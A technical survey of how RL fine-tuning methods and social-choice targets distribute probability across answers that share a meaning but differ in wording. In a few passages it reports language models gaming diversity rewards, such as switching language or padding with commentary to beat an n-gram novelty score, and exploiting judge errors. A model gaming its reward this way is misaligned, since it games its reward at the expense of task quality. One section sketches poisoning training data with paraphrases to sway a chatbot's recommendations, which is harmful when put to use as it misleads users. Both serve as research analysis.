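GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the KL-penalized formula. Under it, equally rewarded responses keep their base-policy probability ratio for every β, so one that starts out 15 times less likely than another stays that way. But small differences in reward change the ratio enormously. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. They conclude that even the optimal policy under this objective often has little variety.

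In their own experiment, training narrowed the model's answers more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with a random number that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base policy favored, and the rest settled on 2. Under the formula, the less likely of two equally rewarded answers never overtakes the other, so the runs that settled on 2 had not reached the target distribution. By contrast, in the toy problem of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, the policy trained with GRPO kept using both rewarded regions.

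The way training code computes the penalty may be part of the explanation. The code estimates the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average while its gradient, which sets the direction of each update, is wrong on average. Of the four versions analyzed in the paper, only one has the right gradient, and it also gave the most accurate models. Another version's gradient averages zero, so it doesn't pull the model back toward the base policy, and it made some training runs unstable.

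GRPO's usual version has the wrong gradient too. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may accidentally penalize the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base policy's responses instead of the new policy's. That would change the target, but the optimal share of each meaning wouldn't depend on its number of wordings. With base shares of 10 percent for risotto and 90 percent for leftovers, rewards of 2 and 1, and β = 1, the optimal share of risotto would be 32 percent instead of 23.

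A model may also be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy with the invalid answers removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. Dymetman tested this on the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The trained model's only input at each step was the previous symbol, so it had no access to the first symbol when generating the last.

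As β fell, the share of valid sequences rose from about 35 percent to nearly 100 percent, while the entropy fell from 3.1 to 0.04. The ideal policy has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, three sequences that each repeat one symbol had 97 percent of the probability, and at β = 0.1 one of them alone had 97 percent. A model that sees only the previous symbol can produce these sequences by copying it.

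Dymetman recommends training toward the ideal policy with a different divergence, such as the forward KL. In the toy problem, however, the model that came closest by that measure kept its variety by giving mostly wrong answers, with only 39 percent valid. The trade-off would be easier for a less limited model, but when Dymetman gave the model both earlier symbols as input, it still collapsed at low β. It put nearly all its probability on one valid sequence before it could learn the proportions of the others. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

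*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the weak sense that every option keeps some probability, even if it is one in a billion.

### Equal shares for every good string

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a reference response z, the one the base policy finds most likely among the good responses in a batch. Every response y whose reward reaches a set threshold then gets the reward

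r(z) + β · ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

MARA gives a good response more extra reward the less likely it is under the base policy. Putting this reward into the KL-penalized formula cancels π₀(y), so all good responses end up equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both about equally often.

Unlike a number, which has essentially one wording, a dinner suggestion has many. If 3 wordings for risotto and 20 for leftovers all pass the threshold, MARA's target gives risotto 3/23, or 13 percent, whatever the base policy's shares were. An ordinary KL penalty would have kept those shares when the rewards were equal, so MARA brings back the duplicate bonus that the penalty had removed. Replacing π₀(y) and π₀(z) with the base probabilities of their meaning classes would give every meaning an equal share, but this requires estimating those probabilities.

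On open-ended chat prompts, the benefit was less clear. A model trained with MARA and the usual KL penalty gave 4.14 functionally different answers on average, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. With the forward KL penalty, MARA reached 4.62. Both MARA versions also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training.

### Why frequent answers can pull ahead

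Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximizing average reward. They consider a policy that chooses among a few outcomes and has one adjustable score for each. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Training raises the score of outcome i at the rate pᵢ·aᵢ, its probability times its advantage, because an outcome contributes to an update only when the policy samples it. For any two outcomes,

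d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ.

If two responses have the same positive advantage, the more frequent one gains probability faster, which widens its lead at an increasing rate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the two probabilities grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable.

The equation is correct, but the exponential growth requires the advantages to stay the same size. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is p₁ + p₂, or 1 − p₃, so both good answers have an advantage of p₃, the probability of the bad one. The equation becomes

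d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) · p₃.

As the policy learns to avoid the bad answer, p₃ approaches zero and the good answers almost stop competing. Let D be the difference between their shares of the good answers' total probability. The equations can be solved exactly, and D³/(1 − D²)² turns out to grow in proportion to the odds of giving a good answer, (1 − p₃)/p₃. If the bad answer starts at 50 percent and the good ones split the rest 60 to 40, the split changes as follows:

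| Probability of the bad answer | Split between the two good answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 to 40 |
| 10% | 69 to 31 |
| 1% | 83 to 17 |
| 0.1% | 93 to 7 |

Each tenfold cut in the bad answer's probability takes roughly ten times as long as the last. In the long run, the ratio between the good answers' probabilities grows with the square root of training time. GRPO usually divides advantages by their standard deviation, which speeds this up, but even then the ratio grows only in proportion to time. A developer who stops training once errors are rare would lose a substantial amount of variety, but not all of it. Language models can collapse faster, because sampling noise adds random drift and a change to one answer also affects others.

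Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty as long as the objective is still expected return. But adding either one changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps every equally good answer. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that penalized training must collapse.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. A frequent outcome still appears in more updates, but each appearance counts for less, and the two effects cancel. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate

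rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ r,

where Σ r is the sum of all outcomes' rewards. The rate is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/Σ r, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. Training in effect maximizes the sum of rᵢ·ln pᵢ, in which raising an outcome from 1 to 2 percent is worth as much as raising an equally good one from 30 to 60. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the shares become 50, 50 and 0 percent, wherever training starts.

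This samples outcomes in proportion to their raw rewards, so adding the same number to every reward changes the outcomes' shares of the probability. Many mediocre outcomes can also receive more total probability than a few excellent ones. Neither problem arises when every valid answer gets 1 and every invalid answer gets 0.

IPS-GRPO adds this correction to GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the program works out each response's outcome and counts how often each outcome appears. It divides each response's reward by its outcome's frequency in the group, or by a set minimum if the frequency is lower, then does an ordinary GRPO update.

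Suppose a group has four dinner suggestions, all with a reward of 1. Three are different wordings of "eat the leftovers" and one suggests risotto. Leftovers have a frequency of 3/4, so each wording's reward becomes 1.33, while risotto's becomes 4. Subtracting the average of 2 gives each leftovers wording an advantage of −0.67 and risotto an advantage of +2. If the program counts exact strings instead, every response has a frequency of 1/4 and a scaled reward of 4. All four advantages are then zero, so the update doesn't discourage the model from suggesting leftovers. Even with perfect estimates of the string probabilities, counting strings would push the model toward giving every wording an equal share, so leftovers with 20 wordings would again get more probability than risotto with 3.

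Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by defining outcomes precisely. On a grid with four equally good peaks, GRPO ended up on one, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. Another grid had two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy should choose the first 35/42 of the time, or 83 percent. GRPO chose it almost every time, which is even more often than the formula predicts, while IPS-GRPO chose the two at similar frequencies. A model that writes text might behave differently.

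HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, is closer to ordinary language-model use. Its problems have a known, finite set of valid answers, so researchers can measure what fraction of them a model finds. The benchmark also merges equivalent answers, treating "x AND y" and "y AND x" as the same Boolean expression. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
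|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | 32% | 90% |
| Finding Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These gains depend on the settings. In the causal task, the method found only 18 percent of the answers with groups of four responses, hardly better than GRPO. A meaning with a probability of 1 percent appears in about 4 percent of such groups, and the method can't reward it in the others. Larger groups usually helped, but with a minimum frequency of 0.2, the method found 44 percent of the answers with groups of 16, 26 percent with groups of 32 and 42 percent with groups of 64. The 44 percent in the table is the best result from any setting tested.

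The molecule results are harder to interpret. In one drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, a standard method. In a second task, the counts were 1,478 and 1. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name as the second, it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 such molecules, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' experiment it found one in 5,000. Some difference in setup must have put REINVENT at a disadvantage, so the comparison is weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

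A chatbot version of IPS would need a judge to decide which answers share a meaning, and the model could exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels one of 16 paraphrases as a new meaning, IPS multiplies that paraphrase's reward by 16, or by 5 if the minimum frequency is set to 0.2. Training would then make the phrasing that caused the mistake more likely.

### DARLING: quality times distinctness

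Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a trained classifier as the judge. Their method, DARLING, groups the n responses to a prompt by meaning and gives each one a distinctness score:

distinctness(y) = number of other responses with a different meaning / (n − 1).

In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming. Two make the same pun on the word "bug," so each differs from two of the three other jokes and scores 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. DARLING multiplies this score by the ordinary reward. For the four dinner suggestions, each leftovers wording gets 1/3 and risotto gets 1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of −0.17 and +0.5.

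With large groups, DARLING measures a meaning's distinctness as about 1 minus its probability. Without a KL penalty, training stops changing the shares when r(m)·(1 − P(m)) is the same for every meaning still in use, so equally good meanings end up with equal shares. If the only meanings are risotto, with a reward of 2, and leftovers, with a reward of 1, risotto gets 67 percent, as it would under IPS. If pizza is added with a reward of 2, leftovers get nothing under DARLING but would get 20 percent under IPS.

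Ordinary GRPO training reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08. With DARLING, the number was 5.49, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, was 55 percent, compared with 49 percent for GRPO. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the NoveltyBench result is weaker evidence than it seems.

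The mathematics results avoid this problem because they depend only on correct answers. On four competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 26.9 percent of problems with one attempt and 61.0 percent with 128. With GRPO, the figures were 23.4 and 53.4 percent. The gain with many attempts suggests that the model tried more approaches.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that scores a response by how many of its four-word sequences appear in no other response. Two paraphrases can share no four-word sequences, so this version rewards new wordings even when the meaning is the same. On the mathematics problems, the model learned to raise its score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy with one attempt was lower than GRPO's.

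The classifier has weaknesses too. In one example, the user asks for a single place to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, a 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterward, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with several lines of reasons. Li and colleagues consider the different reasons in the two Bellroy answers a point in the method's favor. But a classifier that treats a new explanation as a new meaning would encourage the model to add reasons, which the user had asked it to leave out.

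Multiplying scores by distinctness also encourages the model to repeat bad answers if the reward model gives them negative scores. A bad answer with a score of −2 keeps that score if it is unique, but its score rises to −0.67 if its distinctness is 1/3. Developers therefore need to shift all scores above zero before multiplying.

### SetPO: similarity instead of classes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, avoid deciding which responses mean the same thing. They use text embeddings to score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For a response y, let s̄(y) be its average similarity to the other responses in the group. The diversity of the group is then

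D = average of −ln(1 + s̄(y)) over the group.

Each response gets credit equal to D for the whole group minus D for the group without that response. SetPO multiplies this credit by a chosen weight and adds the result to the response's usual advantage.

Suppose the three leftovers wordings among the four dinner suggestions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to risotto. Each leftovers wording has an average similarity of 0.67, and risotto has 0.2, so D = −0.43. Removing risotto raises the remaining average similarities to 0.9 and lowers D to −0.64, so risotto's credit is +0.21. Removing one leftovers wording instead raises D to −0.35, so that wording's credit is −0.08.

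The next table compares the methods on this group, before any division by the standard deviation:

| Method | Each leftovers wording | Risotto |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| IPS-GRPO, counting strings | 0 | 0 |
| IPS-GRPO, counting meanings | −0.67 | +2.00 |
| DARLING | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| SetPO, with a weight of 1 | −0.08 | +0.21 |

Adding SetPO to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics tests from 47.2 to 52.8 percent. Adding it to DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, produced a smaller gain, from 51.7 to 53.8 percent. On the Countdown number puzzle, a smaller model found at least two different solutions to 415 problems with SetPO and to 351 without it.

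Because SetPO adds its diversity credit instead of multiplying by it, a wrong answer can earn credit for being unusual. If every response in a group is wrong, the ordinary advantages are all zero and the model learns only from the diversity credit. DARLING multiplies, so a wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however distinct it is. SetPO also depends on what the embeddings measure. If they respond to style or language as well as meaning, the model can earn credit by rewriting the same suggestion as a poem. If they mostly capture the topic, they may give "eat the leftovers" and "throw out the leftovers" a high similarity.

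### Symmetry in generative flow networks

GFlowNets are networks that build objects step by step, and different routes to the same object are the exact counterpart of paraphrases. They treat probability as a flow from an empty start through partly built objects to finished ones. As Deleu and colleagues describe, the flow into each partly built object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow out of a finished object must equal its reward. If two routes lead to the same molecule, their flows add up to the molecule's reward.

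This works only if the program recognizes that the molecules are the same. Suppose it builds molecules from three identical atoms and numbers them as it goes. A chain can have any of the three atoms in the middle, which gives three numbered versions. A triangle has only one, because every atom is connected to the other two. If the program treats each version as a separate object with the full reward, it samples the chain three times as often as a triangle with the same reward.

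A graph with n nodes has n!/s numbered versions, where s is the number of ways to renumber it without changing its connections. More symmetric graphs have fewer versions, so an uncorrected sampler produces them too rarely. When the sampler builds with ready-made fragments, it instead produces symmetric ones too often, because a ring with six interchangeable attachment points gives it six actions with the same result.

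*Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) corrects this by identifying equivalent actions during construction, and reports promising results on synthetic data. But checking whether two graphs are the same takes a lot of computation. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* avoids the repeated checks by multiplying the finished graph's reward by s. In the three-atom example, s is 2 for the chain and 6 for the triangle, so the chain's three versions get a total weight of 3 × 2 = 6 and the triangle's single version gets 1 × 6 = 6.

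Nobody has such a formula for the number of ways to suggest leftovers, so a GFlowNet that writes text would need another way to merge paraphrases. Sinha and colleagues' HypoSpace tests included FlowRL, which applies flow matching to language models. FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

### Voting and choosing a meaning first

Developers can also count meanings after training, when the model answers a question. In majority voting, the model writes several solutions, and a program returns the most common final answer. Different wordings of the same answer count together, so an answer doesn't lose votes by having many wordings. Suppose a model suggests risotto 45 percent of the time, always in the same words, and leftovers 55 percent of the time, spread evenly over 20 wordings. The most probable string is the risotto suggestion, but a vote over meanings usually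 picks leftovers.

Voting works well for mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare and the most common one is often right, but for advice it exaggerates any imbalance in the policy. If duplicates have reduced risotto's share to 29 percent, a vote over 11 samples picks risotto only 7 percent of the time.

When nobody knows the correct answers, some developers train on the results of such votes, rewarding each response that agrees with the majority. This makes frequent answers more frequent, the opposite of what IPS does. A model can even learn to give the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks the easiest way to learn this by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can agree with the majority more often only by changing its reasoning. Its proof that this prevents collapse assumes that degenerate reasoning would differ from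 the base policy in a constant fraction of its tokens, so that the KL penalty grows with the response's length.

To keep several meanings in use, a program can choose a meaning first and a wording second. It might draw 20 responses, group them by meaning, pick a group with whatever probabilities the designer wants, and return one response from that group. If risotto has a reward of 2 and leftovers a reward of 1, it could pick risotto 73 percent of the time, regardless of how many samples or wordings each has. The model needs no retraining, but every answer requires 20 generations plus the grouping. Rare meanings can also be missed. A meaning with a probability of 2 percent is absent from 67 percent of sets of 20 responses.

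A model could instead write a short label for the answer's meaning, such as "risotto," before the answer. The label's probability would then be the probability of the meaning, which the nested objective described earlier requires and a language model normally can't compute. This would work only if each meaning had a single label and the answer matched it. Otherwise the model could earn a diversity bonus by varying the labels while recommending the same meal every time.

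### How the methods compare

| Method | Shares it aims for | What it must recognize | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Equally good meanings keep their base shares | Nothing | Training may miss the target |
| MARA | Equal for every good string | Nothing | Favors meanings with many wordings |
| IPS-GRPO | Proportional to each meaning's reward | Meaning classes | Large groups of samples |
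| DARLING | Equal for equally good meanings; weaker ones may get nothing | Meaning classes | A trained classifier and many comparisons |
| SetPO | More even, with no fixed formula | Degrees of similarity | Embeddings and a weight to tune |
| GFlowNet with symmetry correction | Proportional to each object's reward | Exact equivalence | Counting symmetries, which is impossible for text |
| Majority voting | Everything to the most common meaning | Meaning classes | Several samples per answer |
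| Meaning first, then wording | Whatever the designer chooses | Meaning classes | Many samples per answer, and rare meanings go missing |

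## What an alignment target should say about meanings and wordings

Methods that count meanings don't determine how much probability each meaning should get. When 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the five targets compared here give that answer between 39 and 100 percent of the probability. The targets also differ in whether they need a list of meanings and in how easily adding paraphrases influences them.

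### Five targets for one question

Suppose 60 percent of the public would like a chatbot to suggest risotto, 40 percent would like it to suggest leftovers, and nobody cares about the wording. Risotto again has 3 wordings and leftovers have 20. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives each risotto wording a reward ln(1.5), or 0.41, higher than each leftovers wording. The base policy suggests risotto 30 percent of the time.

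| Target | Risotto's share | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward | 100% | The highest score |
| Stay close to the base policy (KL penalty) | 39% at β = 1, 96% at β = 0.1 | The habits of the training text, adjusted for reward |
| Give each meaning probability by its reward | 60% at β = 1, 98% at β = 0.1 | Quality, with some variety among meanings |
| Give each meaning the share of people who prefer it | 60% | Representation |
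| Use a clone-independent lottery | 100% | The majority's choice between any two answers |

A Boltzmann policy that treats each wording as a separate option gives risotto 18 percent at β = 1. The third target matches the public's split at β = 1 only because Bradley–Terry is a Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

The targets differ more when there are three meanings. In the population described earlier that also considers pizza, risotto beats each of the other dishes in a majority vote, so the lottery still always selects it. But only 30 percent of people rank risotto first, while 40 percent rank leftovers first and 30 percent pizza. Giving each meaning a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first therefore makes leftovers the most common suggestion. Giving meanings probability by their fitted rewards at β = 1 yields about 40 percent for risotto, 37 for leftovers and 23 for pizza.

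### The case for clone independence

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory when people disagree about how a chatbot should behave. It recommends considering independence of clones, among other properties.

In their example, a group chooses between a Chinese restaurant, which 52 percent prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, each floor gets 26 percent of the first-place votes, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. Restaurants rarely have clones, but Conitzer and colleagues expect near-identical chatbot responses to be common, so they consider the property important for alignment.

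As in Tideman's original definition, adding a clone may still change which of the clones wins. A chatbot could therefore give one wording for leftovers more probability than another without raising the total probability of leftovers.

### Maximal lotteries

The lottery in the table is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a single winner. It comes from a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces one response, and a randomly chosen person picks the better of the two. A maximal lottery is a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time:

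π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′).

If one response wins a majority against every other, the only solution is to play it all the time. Voting theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner. Risotto is the Condorcet winner in the example, so it gets 100 percent of the probability.

The lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 64 percent of people prefer risotto to leftovers, 64 percent prefer leftovers to pizza, and 55 percent prefer pizza to risotto. The winning margins are 28, 28 and 10 percentage points. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so risotto and pizza get 42 percent each and leftovers get 15.

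Adding a second wording for pizza gives a player no new way to win, because it has the same chance as the first against risotto and leftovers. The two wordings share pizza's 42 percent, and the other dishes keep their probabilities. As explained earlier, standard reward learning would move leftovers into first place in such a population.

How a meaning's probability is split among its wordings depends on which ones people prefer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes a property called composition-consistency, under which each clone gets the same fraction of the option's probability as it would get in a vote among the clones alone. If an option has a probability of 1/2 and a vote between its two clones would yield 2/3 and 1/3, the clones get 1/3 and 1/6. In a maximal lottery, a wording that a majority prefers to its paraphrases gets the whole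 share of its class.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that only maximal lotteries satisfy both composition-consistency and population-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Rules that don't use probabilities can't have both properties. The proof treats the electorate as a set of fractions, and Brandl and Brandt extend it to finite electorates.

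### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns this game into a way to train language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model's scores, the preference model's prediction for risotto against leftovers doesn't directly depend on how often pizza appears in the data. The language model then trains against versions of itself until it approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy.

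Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent pick either response with equal probability. They also trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favorite color, using 2,048 simulated comparisons per dataset. Three of five simulated people preferred blue to red. With only those two colors, the model gave blue nearly all the probability whether it was trained with RLHF or a Nash-style method. They then added green, which the three blue supporters ranked last and the two red supporters ranked second. The model trained with RLHF switched to red, while the one trained with the Nash-style method still favored blue.

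Halpern and colleagues describe a result that gives another argument for the method. Comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, so any policy learned from them may miss the response with the highest average reward. A policy's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the policy's own. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow Bradley–Terry, distortion grows with η, which sets how reliably annotators pick the response they prefer. For large η, distortion is at least about η for RLHF without a KL penalty and at most about η/2 for Nash learning. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee lower distortion than that.

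In practice, developers add a KL penalty to Nash learning. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the game then has a single solution, known as a quantal response equilibrium. It has a familiar form:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This is a Boltzmann policy whose reward is a response's win rate against the policy itself. In the 60/40 example, risotto's win rate is always 0.1 higher than that of leftovers. With a base share of 30 percent and τ = 0.1, risotto gets 54 percent.

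As with other KL penalties, the effect of duplicates now depends on the base policy. If that policy is uniform over the 23 wordings, risotto gets only 29 percent of the probability at τ = 0.1, and the lottery no longer protects against clones.

### Objections to the lottery

The most obvious complaint is that 40 percent of people never get the answer they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer preferred by just over 50 percent of people still gets all the probability, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. Munos and colleagues give an example more favorable to the lottery, in which the preferences of three types of people form a cycle. As the types become more or less common, the lottery changes gradually, while RLHF jumps from one answer to another.

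Changing the payoffs of the game can't reliably produce a 60/40 split. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the win probability guarantees a unique equilibrium matching a chosen target distribution, even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

A response can also lose probability by becoming more popular. In the cycle above, suppose some people who ranked leftovers just ahead of risotto now swap the two, so that 74 percent prefer risotto to leftovers, up from 64. Risotto's probability falls from 42 to 33 percent, and pizza's rises from 42 to 56. Leftovers beat pizza, but they now lose to risotto by so much that the lottery gives them less probability and pizza more.

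### Properties to demand

A developer might ask for the following:

- Duplicating a wording changes no meaning's share.
- Subdividing one class doesn't change the shares of the others.
- As two responses become more similar, the shares approach what they would be if the responses were duplicates.
- Raising a response's reward, or its place in people's rankings, never lowers its class's share.
- Nobody can gain influence by adding paraphrases.

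| Target | Duplicates | Subdivision | Near-duplicates | Higher reward | Added paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward | No effect, except in ties | No effect | Can reverse a near-tie | Never hurts | No gain if rewards are accurate |
| KL penalty | No effect if they divide a fixed base share | No effect | Gradual | Never hurts | Gain if the base policy learns from them |
| Meanings by reward | No effect | Changes the shares | Jump when classes merge | Never hurts | Gain if one passes for a new meaning |
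| Share of people | No effect | No effect | Gradual | Never hurts | No gain |
| Maximal lottery | No effect | No effect if people rank the parts together | Can reverse a near-tie | Can hurt | No gain from exact duplicates |

Subdivision is a problem for the third target because each class gets its own weight. If someone divides leftovers into "fry them" and "make soup," and both keep the old reward, risotto's share at β = 1 falls from 60 to 43 percent. If the target instead gives each meaning the share of people who prefer it, the 40 percent who want leftovers divide between frying and soup, and risotto's share doesn't change.

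That target also handles near-duplicates well. Suppose we add a new wording that 98 percent of people rank right next to an existing one. Only the other 2 percent could switch to it from an unrelated answer, so the unrelated answers together lose at most 2 percentage points.

Maximal lotteries don't have this protection. Suppose 50.1 percent of people prefer risotto to "Eat the leftovers," but 50.1 percent prefer a slightly better wording, "Finish the leftovers," to both. Adding the new wording moves all the probability from risotto to leftovers. Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can change a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are.

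Some voting rules that pick a single winner have the same weakness. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies three rules whose results perfect clones cannot change, including instant-runoff voting. With four or more candidates, near-clones can change the result under all three, even if almost all voters rank them together. However, in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating groups, removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often the closer they were to being perfect clones. A method that can fail in theory may therefore still work well on most prompts.

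### Adding paraphrases to win influence

One reason Brandl and colleagues give for wanting composition-consistency is that a planner might deliberately add similar versions of an option. For chatbots, Procaccia and colleagues argue for making reward learning robust to clones because it protects against both manipulation and accidental duplication.

Suppose a rice company wants chatbots to recommend risotto. The base policy recommends it 30 percent of the time because it learned from 1,000 recommendations, 300 of them for risotto. The company publishes 1,000 more recommendations for risotto, each worded differently so that a filter for exact repeats won't remove them. A base policy that reproduces the combined data recommends risotto 65 percent of the time. KL-penalized training at β = 1 then raises that to 74 percent, compared with 39 percent without the company's texts. The penalty is the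 same whether the new texts came from a thousand cooks or one company.

Attackers can promote an answer by adding paraphrases of a different one. In the earlier example with average win rates, a second wording for pizza moved leftovers ahead of risotto, so someone who wanted to promote leftovers could add pizza suggestions to the comparison data.

If each meaning's probability equals the share of annotators who prefer it, adding paraphrases no longer raises that probability, but adding annotators who prefer it still does. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can benefit by taking part under several accounts. A company that controls a tenth of the annotator accounts could decide where a tenth of the probability goes, so developers would have to check who the annotators are.

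### Pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, which the paper calls Overton pluralism. It can adopt a particular perspective on request, or it can match the distribution of answers in a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last goal, distributional pluralism, as

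P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the model's distribution, P_H is the distribution among people in group g, and x is the question. The paper points out that P_H is an estimate and therefore uncertain.

For long answers, y has to be a class of answers rather than an exact text, because two people almost never write the same paragraph. Distributional pluralism therefore depends on a partition of answers by meaning. Opinion surveys provide one through their fixed answer options, but an open question, such as one about dinner, has no predefined options. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses survey data and finds that 57 percent of the question–country pairs in one collection, GlobalOpinionQA, have no option with more than 60 percent support. Models still tended to put too much probability on one option.

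Kim and colleagues try to recover the public's split from pairwise comparisons, without knowing who belongs to which group. The share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other answer. Their method estimates the shares by rescaling these upper limits to add up to 100 percent. In the population that also considers pizza, the limits are 55 percent for risotto, 40 for leftovers and 30 for pizza, so the estimates are 44, 32 and 24. The true shares are 30, 40 and 30. The estimates can't always be exact, because populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons.

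The method also needs someone to merge paraphrases. When the options are the two meanings, it gives risotto exactly 60 percent. If it treats the 23 wordings as separate options, and people choose evenly between paraphrases, the lowest win rate against any other wording is 50 percent for each risotto wording and 40 percent for each leftovers wording. The total weights are then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for risotto and 20 × 0.4 = 8 for leftovers, so risotto gets 16 percent, even though most people prefer it and the method is designed for proportional representation.

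Even when responses are correctly grouped by meaning, a policy that represents people's preferences proportionally can produce responses that people prefer less often. In a test on movie rankings, people preferred recommendations from Kim and colleagues' most proportional policy to random ones 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. However, RLHF gave zero probability to some movies that people ranked first.

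### The case for leaving counts alone

Most users ask a question once and see one answer. They can't tell whether the chatbot would have suggested something else to the next person, and if both answers are good, they have little reason to care. Correcting the split would then take extra work and introduce new errors for a benefit no user notices.

But a single answer can be the wrong one for the person who gets it. If the chatbot always suggests risotto, 60 percent of users get the suggestion they prefer. If it follows the public's 60/40 split, only 52 percent do, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A Boltzmann policy over wordings at β = 1 suggests risotto 18 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 44 percent. This counts against proportional shares, and even more against letting the number of wordings determine the shares.

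Brandl and colleagues argue that lotteries are easier to accept when a group often makes the same kind of decision, such as where to have lunch. A chatbot answers the same question many times, though usually for different people. It could instead put both suggestions in the same answer, so that everyone sees the one they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues propose voting rules that pick several responses and combine them into a list, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. A list works less well when the user wants a short story or a single decision, and it still requires judging which answers differ enough to include.

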